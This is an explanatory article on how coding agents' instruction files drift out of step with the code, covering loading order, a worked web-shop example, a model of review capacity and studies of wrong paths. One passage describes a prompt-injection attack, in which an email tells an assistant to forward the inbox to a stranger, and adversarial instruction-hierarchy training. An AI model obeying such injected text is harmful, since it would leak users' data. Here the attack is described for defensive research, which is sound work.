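# Drift between coding agents' instruction files and the code they describe

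## What instruction files say and how they come to disagree with the code

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read, edit and test code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding agent in GitHub Copilot. When a developer asks for a new feature, the agent looks for the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and revises its work based on the results. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern.

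Many projects keep an instruction file for coding agents, a text file in the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its change history) that the agent loads by default. It usually lists where things are, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. Lines go out of date as the code changes, and some were never accurate. Drift is the resulting disagreement between the file and the code, tools or running system it describes.

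### How the file reaches the model

The harness, the software around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and returns their results. At the start of a session, the input would otherwise contain nothing about the project, so the harness adds the instruction file to it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md file from the working folder and every folder above it, joins the texts, and delivers them in a user message right after the system prompt, the opening instructions from the tool's maker. A user-level file, which sits in the developer's own settings folder and applies to every project, comes earlier in the same text. Claude Code loads files in subfolders only when the agent opens something there. Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model reads them and tries to comply, but no mechanism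 forces it to.

Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it gathers the files once per run, before starting work, beginning with the user-level file and then going from the project's root down to the working folder. It stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. Under Codex's built-in prompt, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), the agent must follow the instruction file covering any file it changes. It does not need to reread the root file, which is already in the input.

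Loading order matters for drift because the model reads the instruction file before it sees any code. It sees code only when it opens a file, and that code arrives as tool output, which models rank below instructions. The agent loads the instruction file without comparing it to the repository, so incorrect lines reach the model in the same form as correct ones.

### File names, tools and adoption

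Each toolmaker started with its own file name, but the tools are converging on AGENTS.md. According to the format's website, AGENTS.md, the file must be in Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) but needs no particular fields or headings. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support in August of that year. Claude Code added support on 18 September 2026 with version 2.1.277, which by default reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it.

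The loading rules in the table come from the toolmakers' pages and *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The counts come from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), which covers 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories checked on 16 October 2026.

| File | Tools that read it | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Codex, Copilot, Cursor; Claude Code if there is no CLAUDE.md; Gemini CLI after a change of settings | 21.7% |
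| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code, Copilot | 15.1% |
| .github/copilot-instructions.md | Copilot | 4.5% |
| GEMINI.md | Gemini CLI, Copilot | 0.8% |

Of these repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root, as did 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found instruction files in only 466 of 10,000 mature repositories. The two teams selected projects differently, so the gap reflects selection as well as growth in the use of these files.

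The same AGENTS.md can give two agents different text. Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, points out that some harnesses replace a reference such as `@path` with the contents of the file it names, while others document no such feature. Most projects that have both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md use CLAUDE.md only as a pointer to AGENTS.md, but Zarzycki counted 598 repositories in which both files have their own content. If a developer in one of those repositories corrects a line in AGENTS.md but forgets the matching line in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code on default settings keeps loading the old version.

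### What the files contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and analysed a random sample of 332 by hand. Two people sorted the contents of each sampled file into 16 categories, and a third settled their disagreements. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the sampled files, implementation details such as code style in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1% and build commands in 63.0%. Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

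Zarzycki had a model apply the same 16 categories to instruction files from the popular repositories of October 2026. After a correction for the model's tendency to assign too many labels, an estimated 70% of the files covered architecture and 28% covered security. The higher security figure may not mean that developers have started to write more about security, because the samples differ in kind as well as in date. The architecture figure changed less between the samples. It also matters more for drift in general, because about two thirds of the files contain statements about how the code is arranged, and a reorganisation can make those statements false.

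### Four kinds of statement

Some lines can be false and others cannot, so it helps to sort them by what would count against them.

A *description* states a fact about the code, such as "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/", one of Anthropic's examples of a well-written instruction. It is concrete enough to verify, as Anthropic recommends, but being that specific also means it becomes false if someone moves the folder.

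A *command to run*, such as `npm test`, implies that the command exists and does its job. If it doesn't, the failure may not be obvious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an obsolete build command that leads an agent to modify generated output or skip a required check.

A *rule of conduct* governs how the agent works. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues give the example "Never commit directly to the main branch". (A commit is a recorded change to the repository.) The team may abandon a rule like this, but nothing in the code can prove it wrong.

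A *target rule* states a design that the team wants but existing code does not yet follow. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) includes a sample file with one such rule, which bans importing the date-handling library `moment` and notes that the team is replacing it. Code that still imports `moment` does not refute the rule, because those imports are the reason someone wrote it.

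A line's grammar is a poor guide to whether it describes the code or sets a rule. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read 50 sections on coding conventions and found five styles of writing (descriptive, prescriptive, prohibitive, explanatory and conditional), but a description can be written as an order. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, use the line "Use print() for progress messages". It reads as a rule, but it records how the code looked when the line was written. If the team later moves to a logging module and leaves the line unchanged, it will still read as an order to use print() even though it no longer matches the code.

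The same ambiguity affects measurement. Using models to label the statements, Zarzycki estimates that those in an average repository's files are 52.6% rules, 29.8% descriptions and 17.6% references, meaning commands and pointers to other material. Zarzycki also classified 60 statements without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on description versus rule in 82–83% of cases. Agreement was much weaker when references were included as a third option, because a single line often describes, refers and instructs at once. The percentages are therefore rough, and they do not separate target rules from other rules.

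One practical way to tell a description from a target rule is to ask whether the team would fix a mismatch by changing the file or the code. The team would change the file for a description and the code for a target rule.

### Three ways to be false

A *stale claim* was true when written and became false when the code changed. Xu and Wu found an AGENTS.md in Codex's own repository that for 24 days contained an instruction to update a document someone had already deleted. Treude and Baltes describe a CLAUDE.md in the workflow tool dagu that names a function, `runDAGs`, which no longer exists, apparently because a developer renamed it while rewriting the interface.

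Developers do edit these files; 81.8% of the sets Zarzycki examined had changed since their creation. But the edits add instructions more often than they remove them, so old lines tend to stay. Of the 100 commits to existing instruction files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, 66 added instructions, 32 changed the wording or scope of existing ones, and 19 removed some. Treude and Baltes also point out a problem that long predates coding agents: compilers and automated tests constantly check code and catch inconsistencies quickly, whereas documentation depends on someone remembering to update it.

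A claim that is *wrong from the start* was already false when someone wrote it. The author may have misremembered the code or never looked at the relevant part. Ghimire and Damian found dependency rules (statements of which parts of a system may or may not import which others) that existing code already broke when the rules were written. Errors may also enter through generated or copied text. About 15.8% of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census match the signature of a tool's file generator, and 3.4% share a paragraph word for word with projects of at least two other owners. These figures measure where the text came from, not whether it is accurate, so the number of errors that enter this way is unknown. Claims that were wrong from the start look identical to stale ones in the current repository, so telling them apart requires the project's history.

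Finally, a line may be *true only as a goal*. A target rule correctly states what the team wants, but it is false if the agent reads it as a description of the existing code. A developer who changed the rule to match the code would delete the plan. Leaving the rule as it is gives the agent what Ghimire and Damian describe as mixed signals, because the rule conflicts with the code the agent learns from.

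Treude and Baltes call drift, the gradual divergence between instruction files and the projects they describe, *context rot*. They note that the phrase more often refers to the loss of quality in a model's output as its input grows long. That loss would occur even with an accurate instruction file.

### An example: a web shop with a six-line file

Suppose a small online shop, written in TypeScript, keeps this AGENTS.md at the root of its repository:

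```
1. Request handlers live in `src/api/`.
2. Run the tests with `npm test`.
3. Write log messages with `console.log`.
4. Never import from `src/payments/` in `src/catalog/`.
5. Call other services with `fetch`, not `axios`; we are phasing `axios` out.
6. Middleware checks the user's permissions on every request.
```

A request handler is the code that answers one type of web request, and middleware is code that requests pass through on the way to a handler. `axios` is a library for sending requests to other services, and `fetch` is the built-in alternative.

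Two of the lines contradicted the code from the beginning. Whoever wrote line 4 believed that the catalogue did not use the payments module, but a file in `src/catalog/` had long imported a rounding function from it. Line 5's author knew that eight files still used `axios` and wanted to reduce that number, which the wording makes clear. Because line 4 has no such wording, a later reader who finds the import cannot tell whether the author was wrong about the code or was setting a goal for it.

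Three months later, a developer makes a commit that moves the handlers from `src/api/` to `src/routes/`, replaces every `console.log` with a call to a new logging module, and adds a page from which the shop's accounting program can download all orders. The accounting program has no user account, so the developer registers the page before the permission check. The shop's web framework runs middleware and handlers in the order they were registered, so it answers requests for the page before the check can run.

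All tests pass. The developer has updated the folder names in them, and no test checks log output. The existing permission tests cover the old handlers, which still use the middleware. A new test checks that a request for the list of orders succeeds, but no test makes the same request as someone without permission. No test reads AGENTS.md, and the commit doesn't change it.

| Line | Kind of statement | On the day of writing | After the commit |
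|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Handler folder | Description | True | Stale |
| 2. Test command | Command to run | True | True |
| 3. Logging | Rule of conduct that implies a description | True | Stale |
| 4. Import ban | Rule of conduct that implies a description | Wrong from the start | Still wrong |
| 5. `axios` | Target rule | True only as a goal | True only as a goal |
| 6. Permissions | Description | True | Stale |

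The next day another developer asks an agent to add a page for downloading customer addresses. The harness loads all six lines. An agent that relied on them would create a new `src/api/` folder and log with `console.log`, and a reviewer would probably notice both. The agent might also leave out a permission check, because line 6 assigns those checks to the middleware. If it then modeled the new page on the order download and registered it in the same place, anyone with the link could download the addresses, and the tests would still pass.

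## Why agents give the file more weight than the code

Before a coding agent edits a file, it has usually read both the stale line in the instruction file and the code that contradicts it. In Xu and Wu's experiments, agents followed the stale line in about nine of ten choices. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) had already reported that agents obey a written rule over contradicting code, but did not explain why. Xu and Wu's explanation is that people word descriptions as commands, harnesses deliver the file as an instruction, and developers train models to rank instructions above tool output.

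### From a line in a file to an instruction

Line 3 of the web shop's file, "Write log messages with `console.log`", describes the shop's code but is worded as an order, and it didn't change when the shop moved to a logging module.

The second step is delivery. Like Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex) puts the instruction file in a user message, the type that also carries the developer's requests. Claude Code adds a preamble telling the model that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI has no such preamble. It heads the message with the project's path and encloses the text in a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. The model's input then has this order:

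| Order | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Type of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's opening instructions | OpenAI's opening instructions | System prompt |
| 2 | Preamble, user-level CLAUDE.md, project CLAUDE.md | Heading, user-level AGENTS.md, project AGENTS.md | User message |
| 3 | The developer's request | The developer's request | User message |
| 4 | Each code file the agent opens | Each code file the agent opens | Tool output |

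The copy in the model's input can also be older than the file on disk. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, Claude Code does not reread CLAUDE.md on each turn. If an agent moves a folder and corrects the file in the same session, the old path stays in its input until the developer reloads the file or starts a new session.

The third step is ranking. Developers train models to follow system and user messages over text that tools return, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. In the shop, the agent therefore receives line 3 as a request from the developer, but sees every call to the new logging module as tool output. Xu and Wu point out that each arrangement makes sense on its own. A team's conventions have no effect unless agents treat them as instructions, and the ranking protects agents from hostile text. Together, the two arrangements cause problems when an instruction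 describes code that has since changed.

### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced the ranking as a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to read the latest email, which contains an order to forward every message in the inbox to a stranger. A model that gives all text equal standing may obey the email, so the paper ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output.

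"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source, using two types of example. For compatible instructions, a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" was split into parts placed at different ranks, and the model was trained to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it was trained to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. The training examples treated any instruction in a web search result as conflicting.

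*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule precisely, using four ranks, from highest to lowest: system, developer (whoever built the application), user and tool. The model starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the ranks in that order. At each rank, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that rank's instructions, unless none do, in which case it ignores the conflicting instructions and leaves the set unchanged.

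In the shop example, line 3 allows only responses that log with `console.log`. If the model reads the existing code as an instruction to use the logging module instead, no response can satisfy both, so the model discards the code's convention because tool output ranks lower. If the model reads the code only as information, the code doesn't narrow the set of allowed responses, so the model still follows the stale line.

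IH-Challenge is a training dataset. Each task gives a model a high-ranked constraint, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and a second model writes lower-ranked messages to try to make the first model break it. A small program checks the result. Training on these tasks raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of following the higher-ranked instruction from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Guo and colleagues trained only that model, so their result does not show how strongly the ranking holds in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the models Xu and Wu tested. Models may also learn the ranking without a special dataset. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training conversations reinforce it, because the responses nearly always follow the system prompt.

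The hierarchy ranks instructions, however, and a disagreement between a file and the code is often about facts. Wallace and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game. The search results contain the score and an injected order to email the conversation to an attacker. The trained model ignores the order and reports the score, so it can reject a command in tool output and still use a fact from the same output. The training sets described in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also concern competing instructions.

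The explanation therefore fits line 3, which gives an order, better than line 1, "Request handlers live in `src/api/`", which only describes the code. If an agent looks for that folder and the tool output shows it is missing, hierarchy training gives the agent no reason to believe the line instead. Xu and Wu tested coding conventions, which tell the agent how to write code, so their results are weaker evidence of how agents treat plain descriptions.

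### What OpenAI asks its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses a similar ranking, called the chain of command. It gives tool messages "No Authority" by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* places the chain of command at the core of the spec.

Other OpenAI provisions complicate Xu and Wu's explanation. When a user asks a coding assistant for a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. The user implicitly delegates authority to these files and comments, even when they appear in tool output. A model following this provision would give weight both to an AGENTS.md it opened with a tool and to a comment in the shop's code saying "use the logging module".

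The Model Spec also excludes instructions that the model suspects are mistaken. An agent that has read line 3 and then found the logging module throughout the code has reason to suspect that line 3 is mistaken. If acting on a doubtful instruction could have serious consequences, the model should ask for confirmation first. A later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so a developer can override line 3 by asking for the logging module in the request, without editing the file.

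Under the Model Spec, then, a model does not have to follow every stale line, and in some cases it should not. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the spec, so when Codex follows a stale line, it may not be behaving as OpenAI intended.

### Rules placed in different parts of the input

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an agent's input prevail when they conflict. They put a style rule in one part of the input and an incompatible rule in another, gave the agent a fixed task, and then swapped the rules' places in a fresh session. The swap kept a model's preference for one style from looking like a preference for one part of the input. The pilot covered four pairs of rules and nine models, and 889 of its 916 runs had a clear winner.

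| Where the rule was | Mean rank (lower wins more often) |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 |
| Project instruction file | 2.22 |
| User's request | 2.22 |
| Tool description | 3.78 |
| Skill description | 4.56 |

A tool description explains how to use a tool, and a skill description explains when to use a stored procedure. The project file did as well as the user's request, which supports Xu and Wu's claim that a line in the file has the force of an instruction.

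Xu and Wu also cite the pilot as evidence of the hierarchy, but its results fit only partly. Under the hierarchy, the system prompt should override the user's request, but the two tied. Tool descriptions should also do well, because Wallace and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both place them in system messages, the highest rank. If the pilot's harness did the same, tool descriptions lost to project files despite outranking them.

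The pilot does not test the central comparison, because Huang and colleagues put no rules in tool output and included no rules that conflicted with existing code. They also used older models than Xu and Wu did, and only six of the nine models individually produced the full order.

A source that loses conflicts can still influence agents. In a separate test without deliberate conflicts, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions, almost the same as the 79.1% for project files. Agents can also take guidance from tool output when no instruction covers the matter. If a shop file doesn't mention logging, an agent might use the same logging module as the surrounding code.

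### Other explanations

Xu and Wu predicted from their account that agents would follow a stale line even after noticing that the code differs, and that a sentence giving the code precedence would reverse their choice. Both predictions held. Because the project file's text and position stayed the same, the reversal shows that such a sentence can change which source agents follow. It does not show why they followed the file before, since an agent might obey the sentence whether it had favoured the file because of its message type or for some other reason.

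One such reason is *explicitness*. Line 3 states a convention, whereas the agent must infer one from examples in the code. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises developers to write specific, concise instructions because Claude follows those more consistently. The precedence sentence also states explicitly what to do when documentation and code disagree, which may help explain why the agent followed that sentence, from the user-level file, over the project file in the same message.

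Another possible reason is *early position*. The agent reads the file before any code, so the file may shape how it interprets what it finds later. In the Harness-IF pilot, the system prompt tied with the user's request, which comes later. This is some evidence against a general advantage for early or late text, but the pilot did not compare an early instruction with code that the agent opened afterwards.

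The harness may also tell the agent to obey the file. Xu and Wu argue that Claude Code's emphatic preamble is unnecessary, because Codex CLI lacks it and still follows the file. But the Codex system prompt reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* also contains an order to follow the instruction file. If the version Xu and Wu tested contained that order, both agents were explicitly told to obey the file, so the comparison cannot rule out that this influenced them.

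Finally, the agent may be making a reasonable guess about the team's intent. Line 5 specifies `fetch` although eight files still use `axios`, and an agent that followed those files would work against the team's plan. A stale line can look just like a target rule, so an agent that finds code at odds with an instruction may conclude that the code needs to change.

An experiment could separate these accounts by keeping the stale line's wording fixed and changing one other thing at a time:

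| Change to the set-up | Agents should follow the line less often if this mattered |
|---|---|
| Move the line to an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool before any code | Message type, or the harness's order to obey the file |
| Add a code comment that states the current convention as plainly as the line does | Explicitness or intent |
| Deliver the instruction file in a user message after the agent has read the code | Early position |
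| Remove the harness's order to obey the file | That order |
| Show the agent that the team changed the convention after writing the line | Intent |

Xu and Wu's account is plausible, but they did not isolate the effect of message type because they did not move the line into tool output. The first change could also understate that effect in a model that treats project documents as having delegated authority, as the Model Spec recommends. Several causes may operate at once, and they call for different remedies. A harness could present descriptions as information if message type matters most, but if intent matters most, the agent needs to know when and why the convention changed.

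### How faster agents could make drift matter more

Reviewers can catch some of the errors that stale lines cause, but only in the changes they have time to read. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) models what happens when agents produce changes faster than people can review them.

In the model, agents make *r* changes per period, and each change draws on *k* facts about the project. A share *s* of those facts is stale. People can review *c* changes per period, and a review has a chance *d* of catching a change based on a stale fact. The number of such changes that escape review is:

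`r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × [1 − d × min(1, c/r)]`

The first bracket is the chance that a change draws on at least one stale fact. Each fact is current with probability 1 − *s*, so all *k* are current with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The second bracket is the chance that review misses the change. Reviewers read everything when *r* is at most *c*, and only the share *c*/*r* when *r* exceeds *c*.

Suppose each change draws on five facts, people can review *c* changes, and agents produce twice that many. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of the changes they read that draw on a stale fact. If 5% of facts are stale, about 22.6% of changes draw on at least one stale fact. Reviewers read half of all changes, so they catch 40% of the affected ones, and the other 60% go uncaught. That is 2*c* × 0.226 × 0.6, or about 0.27*c*, uncaught changes. If 1% of facts are stale, the number is about 0.06*c*.

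| Changes produced | Share of affected changes caught | Escaping, 5% stale | Escaping, 1% stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 80% | 0.05*c* | 0.01*c* |
| 2*c* | 40% | 0.27*c* | 0.06*c* |
| 4*c* | 20% | 0.72*c* | 0.16*c* |

Doubling output from *c* to 2*c* increases the number of escaping changes sixfold, before rounding. Up to *c*, reviewers miss one affected change in five. They have no time to review changes beyond *c*, so every affected change among those escapes. Gholinejad also assumes that more capable agents attempt larger changes that draw on more facts. In the 5% case at 2*c*, raising *k* from five to ten increases the number of escaping changes from 0.27*c* to 0.48*c*.

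These parameters are illustrative; Gholinejad did not measure them. The model also counts a fact as stale if its source has changed since the last check, even if the fact is still true. Some affected changes will therefore be correct, so the formula gives an upper limit on the errors that escape from this cause.

The model also assumes that facts go stale independently, but in the shop a single commit made three lines stale at once. When stale facts cluster like this, the formula overestimates how many changes draw on at least one of them for the same *s*. It can also underestimate that number because it holds *s* constant as output grows, while agents' own changes can make more facts stale. Gholinejad says that real projects also violate the assumptions of fixed review capacity and a fixed chance of detection, and offers the model as a guide to the direction of the effect rather than its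 size.

To address the problem, Gholinejad also built OSTEON, a Claude Code plugin that checks at the start of each session whether the sources behind recorded facts have changed. Gholinejad doesn't report any measured effect.

Teams could instead add agents as reviewers, which would raise *c*. Gholinejad objects that an agent that reviews by reading may rely on the same outdated knowledge as the agent that wrote the change. In the shop, a reviewing agent would load the same stale line 6 and might approve a customer-address page that has no permission check.

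## How often names and paths in the files are wrong

Gholinejad's model of review used illustrative values of 1% and 5% for the share of facts behind a change that are stale. Part of the real share can be measured, because many lines in instruction files name a file, folder or function, and a program can check whether it exists. Three studies have run such checks on public GitHub repositories. The most carefully checked estimate is that 2.2% of the paths in instruction files are wrong, which is similar to the rate in READMEs, the introductory documents written for people.

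The raw results vary much more widely:

| Study | What it looked for | Sample | References not found | Repositories or files with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treude and Baltes | Code names, including paths | 612 files in 356 repositories | 1.27% | 23.0% of repositories |
| Ghimire and Damian | Paths | 3,602 files in 3,346 projects | 5.3%, or 2.2% without false alarms | 28% of projects |
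| Gholinejad | Paths and file names | 269 files in 205 very popular repositories | 18.8% to 32.5% | 61% to 71% of files |

Most of the variation comes from what each study counted as a reference, how it matched references to the repository, whether it removed false alarms, and whether it reported a share of references or of repositories.

### What each study counted and how it matched

In a June 2026 paper, Treude and Baltes used DOCER, an existing checker for READMEs and wikis, without adapting it to instruction files. DOCER picks out strings that look like code, such as function names, constants and file paths. It searches for each string in the source code at the commit that added the instruction file and at the latest commit. It counts a string as stale if the string is in the source at the earlier commit but not at the latest one.

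Treude and Baltes drew their 356 repositories at random from 4,420 in Galster and colleagues' dataset. DOCER extracted 29,454 candidate strings, of which 18,048 were in the source when the instruction file first appeared. They call these verified references, and 230 had since disappeared. One was a conversion script that the AGENTS.md in mistral.rs still listed. Another was the library `tsyringe`, which the Copilot instructions in Microsoft's pr-metrics still mentioned.

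DOCER drops any string that was missing at the first point, so it cannot detect a name that was wrong from the start. It also misses names that developers later added to the file for code that did not exist at the first point.

Ghimire and Damian (November 2026) started from the same dataset but looked only at path claims. Their program kept text formatted as code if it contained a slash and met at least one of three conditions: it ended in a slash, had a common file extension, or began with a top-level folder such as `src/`. It also rebuilt paths from folder diagrams, which supplied 26% of the claims. It dropped web addresses, placeholders, common build folders, and anything the project tells Git to ignore.

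The program then looked for each path in the project's files at one commit from early 2026. A path could match from the root of the repository or as the end of a longer path. For example, `src/routes/` would match `packages/shop/src/routes/`. This prevents false alarms when an instruction file describes only one package in a repository with several.

On 18 October 2026, Gholinejad took a snapshot of 452 of the most-starred repositories, each with more than 50,000 stars. Of these, 220 had an instruction file at the root or in the `.github` folder. Link targets and text formatted as code counted as paths if they contained a slash or ended in a known file extension, so `config.ts` on its own counted. The matching was stricter than Ghimire and Damian's. A path had to exist relative to the root or to the instruction file's own folder, so a mention of `config.ts` counted as unresolved if the file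 was three folders down.

### From missing paths to real errors

A path that a program cannot find may still be correct, because it may name a file that the build creates or show where users should put something in their own projects. Ghimire and Damian therefore drew a random sample of 300 missing claims, 180 from instruction files and 120 from READMEs. A language model proposed a label for what each claim meant, with evidence, and Ghimire checked these against the repository before setting the final label.

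| Label | Instruction files | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | 76 | 35 |
| Not a path in this repository | 53 | 65 |
| Placeholder or example | 20 | 9 |
| Extraction mistake | 18 | 2 |
| Generated or ignored file | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 180 | 120 |

Only the claims in the first row are real errors. Their share of the sample is the checker's *precision*, which for instruction files is 76 out of 180, or 42%. The program had failed to find 2,182 of 41,090 claims, or 5.3%. If 42% of those are real errors, the error rate is:

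`5.3% × 0.42 = 2.2%`

That is about 920 wrong paths. Because the precision was estimated from a sample, the error rate has a 95% interval of 1.9% to 2.6%.

The same correction matters more for READMEs. The program could not find the paths in 12.2% of their 1,857 path claims, more than twice the rate for instruction files. But only 29% of the missing paths sampled were real errors, because READMEs often show paths in the reader's own project. The estimated error rate is therefore 3.5% (interval 2.7% to 4.6%). In projects where both kinds of document name paths, the estimates are 2.1% for instruction files and 3.3% for READMEs. Ghimire and Damian treat the two as similar.

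Lenient matching could hide errors by accepting a wrong path that resembles a real one. In a check of 100 claims that the program had found, 99 were correct, so this appears to be rare. Only one person judged the paths, after seeing the model's proposed labels, which weakens the review.

Treude and Baltes made a smaller check of the same kind, in which one of them inspected 50 of the 230 stale references and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 ambiguous. The false ones were mostly ordinary English words or generic terms that had once appeared somewhere in the source. If 64% of all 230 were genuine, as in the sample, that would be about 147 references, or 0.8% of those verified. Treude and Baltes present their result as evidence that the method can work, not as a precise measure of how common the problem is.

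Gholinejad recalculated the result under narrower definitions after seeing the first figures, but did not judge references one by one. In the median file, 22% of references were unresolved. Dropping bare extensions such as `.ts` and paths in build and local folders lowered this to 18%. Most of the remaining unresolved references were bare file names. When Gholinejad counted only references containing a slash, the median fell to 9.5%.

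Even the narrowest definition, at 9.5%, includes strings such as `origin/main`, a Git branch name, so the figure is not an error rate. Multiplying it by Ghimire and Damian's 42% would not reliably correct it, because precision depends on the extraction and matching rules, and theirs were different.

Other differences may contribute to the gap. Gholinejad's instruction files had a median age of 220 days, while Ghimire and Damian could follow theirs for a median of 67 days. The projects in Ghimire and Damian's sample had a median of 530 stars, about a hundredth of Gholinejad's minimum. Neither study applied the other's rules to its own files, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rules and how much from the projects.

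### Shares of repositories and shares of references

Treude and Baltes found 230 stale references, which made up 1.27% of references and appeared in 23.0% of repositories. The share of repositories is higher because each had an average of 51 verified references, and a single stale one counted the repository as affected.

If every repository had 51 references and each were stale with an independent chance of 1.27%, about 48% of repositories would have at least one:

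`1 − (1 − 0.0127)^51 ≈ 0.48`

The actual share was less than half that, partly because some repositories have far more references than others. Stale references may also cluster, as they did in the web shop. At least half of the affected repositories had only one stale reference, but one had 20.

False alarms also inflate the share of affected repositories, because a repository whose only flagged reference is a false alarm should not be counted. If 36% of these single references were false alarms or ambiguous, as in the inspected sample, that share would be about 19% or lower.

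Ghimire and Damian's result looks similar when expressed as a share of projects. They found no missing paths in 72% of projects, so 28% had at least one before false alarms were removed. The 5.3% and 23.0% figures are therefore closer than they seem. The estimated 920 real errors are spread over 3,227 projects, or about one for every 3.5 projects.

Gholinejad's headline figure instead measures the share of unresolved references within each file. One unresolved reference can make this share large when a file contains few references, and half of Gholinejad's files had 13 or fewer. For example, the web shop's AGENTS.md names the folders `src/api/`, `src/payments/` and `src/catalog/`. After the commit that moved the request handlers, one of these folders is missing, so 33% of the file's references are unresolved.

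Pooling the references from all files gives long files more influence. The unresolved share is then 32.5% under the original definition and 18.8% when only references with a slash count, both higher than the medians. Files with more references tended to have a larger share unresolved. Longer files may have drifted more, or the extraction rule may produce more false alarms in them.

### When the errors arise and whether anyone fixes them

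Ghimire and Damian replayed each file's history to check whether the missing paths had ever been correct. Of the 2,182 missing paths, 1,737 never existed while the file mentioned them. The other 445 existed when someone added the mention but disappeared later.

Most of the 1,737 were false alarms. In the reviewed sample, only 31% of the paths in this group were real errors, compared with 30 of the 32 that had disappeared. Applying these shares gives about 540 paths that were wrong from the start and about 417 stale ones. So around 56% of real path errors were there from the beginning. (The total is slightly above the earlier 920 because this calculation applies a separate precision to each group.)

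Some of these errors were old names for files that had been renamed before the claim was written, such as `skill.md` for `SKILL.md`. Others came from a planned layout that nobody built, and some seemed to be invented. For 27 of the 76 real errors in the sample, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, which suggests that the file was moved or its folder was renamed.

To measure how quickly correct claims go stale, Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 path claims that were true when written. During the study, the paths behind 1,151 of them disappeared. Some claims were followed for longer than others, so the researchers calculated a rate per *claim-month*, meaning one claim followed for one month. The rate was 0.99 stale claims per 100 claim-months. At that rate, one claim would go stale about every eleven months in a project with nine path claims, the median. In projects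 with path claims in both READMEs and instruction files, the claims went stale at almost the same rate in both.

The rate changed over time, however. Among stale claims with known timing, the median time from writing to staleness was 20 days. About a third went stale within a week, and 59% within a month. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams may write the file while they are still reorganising the code. The study period was also short, with a median of 67 days per file. This lowers the median time to staleness because the study could observe few claims that would take a year to go stale.

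By the end of the study, developers or their agents had corrected or removed 706 of the 1,151 stale claims, or 61%. Most of these fixes were in the same commit that moved or deleted the path:

| What happened to the claim | Approximate number | Share of stale claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the same commit as the code change | 430 | 37% |
| Fixed later | 275 | 24% |
| Still wrong at the end of the study | 445 | 39% |

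In the cases in the first row, the old path and the claim disappeared together, so an agent working from a committed version of the project would never have received the wrong path. Excluding these cases lowers the rate to about 0.6 per 100 claim-months.

At the end of the study, 445 stale claims remained unfixed and had been wrong for a median of 59 days. At least one such claim remained in 6.8% of projects. Only 8% of fixes came more than 30 days after the path disappeared. Ghimire and Damian conclude that people usually fix a stale claim along with the code change or not at all.

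Developers fixed 73% of stale claims in AGENTS.md files, 59% in CLAUDE.md files and 43% in Copilot instructions. Claims in sections about structure or architecture went stale about half as fast as claims elsewhere. The study doesn't establish why, but developers may maintain those sections better, or the main folders they describe may move less often.

### Files that nobody edits

Several studies counted edits to the files instead of checking their contents. dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined 100 files from popular repositories and found 24 that had not changed since their first commit. They call this problem "Init Fossilization", after the `/init` command that many coding agents offer to generate a first version of the file. All 24 projects had further commits after adding the file, and two had more than 1,500.

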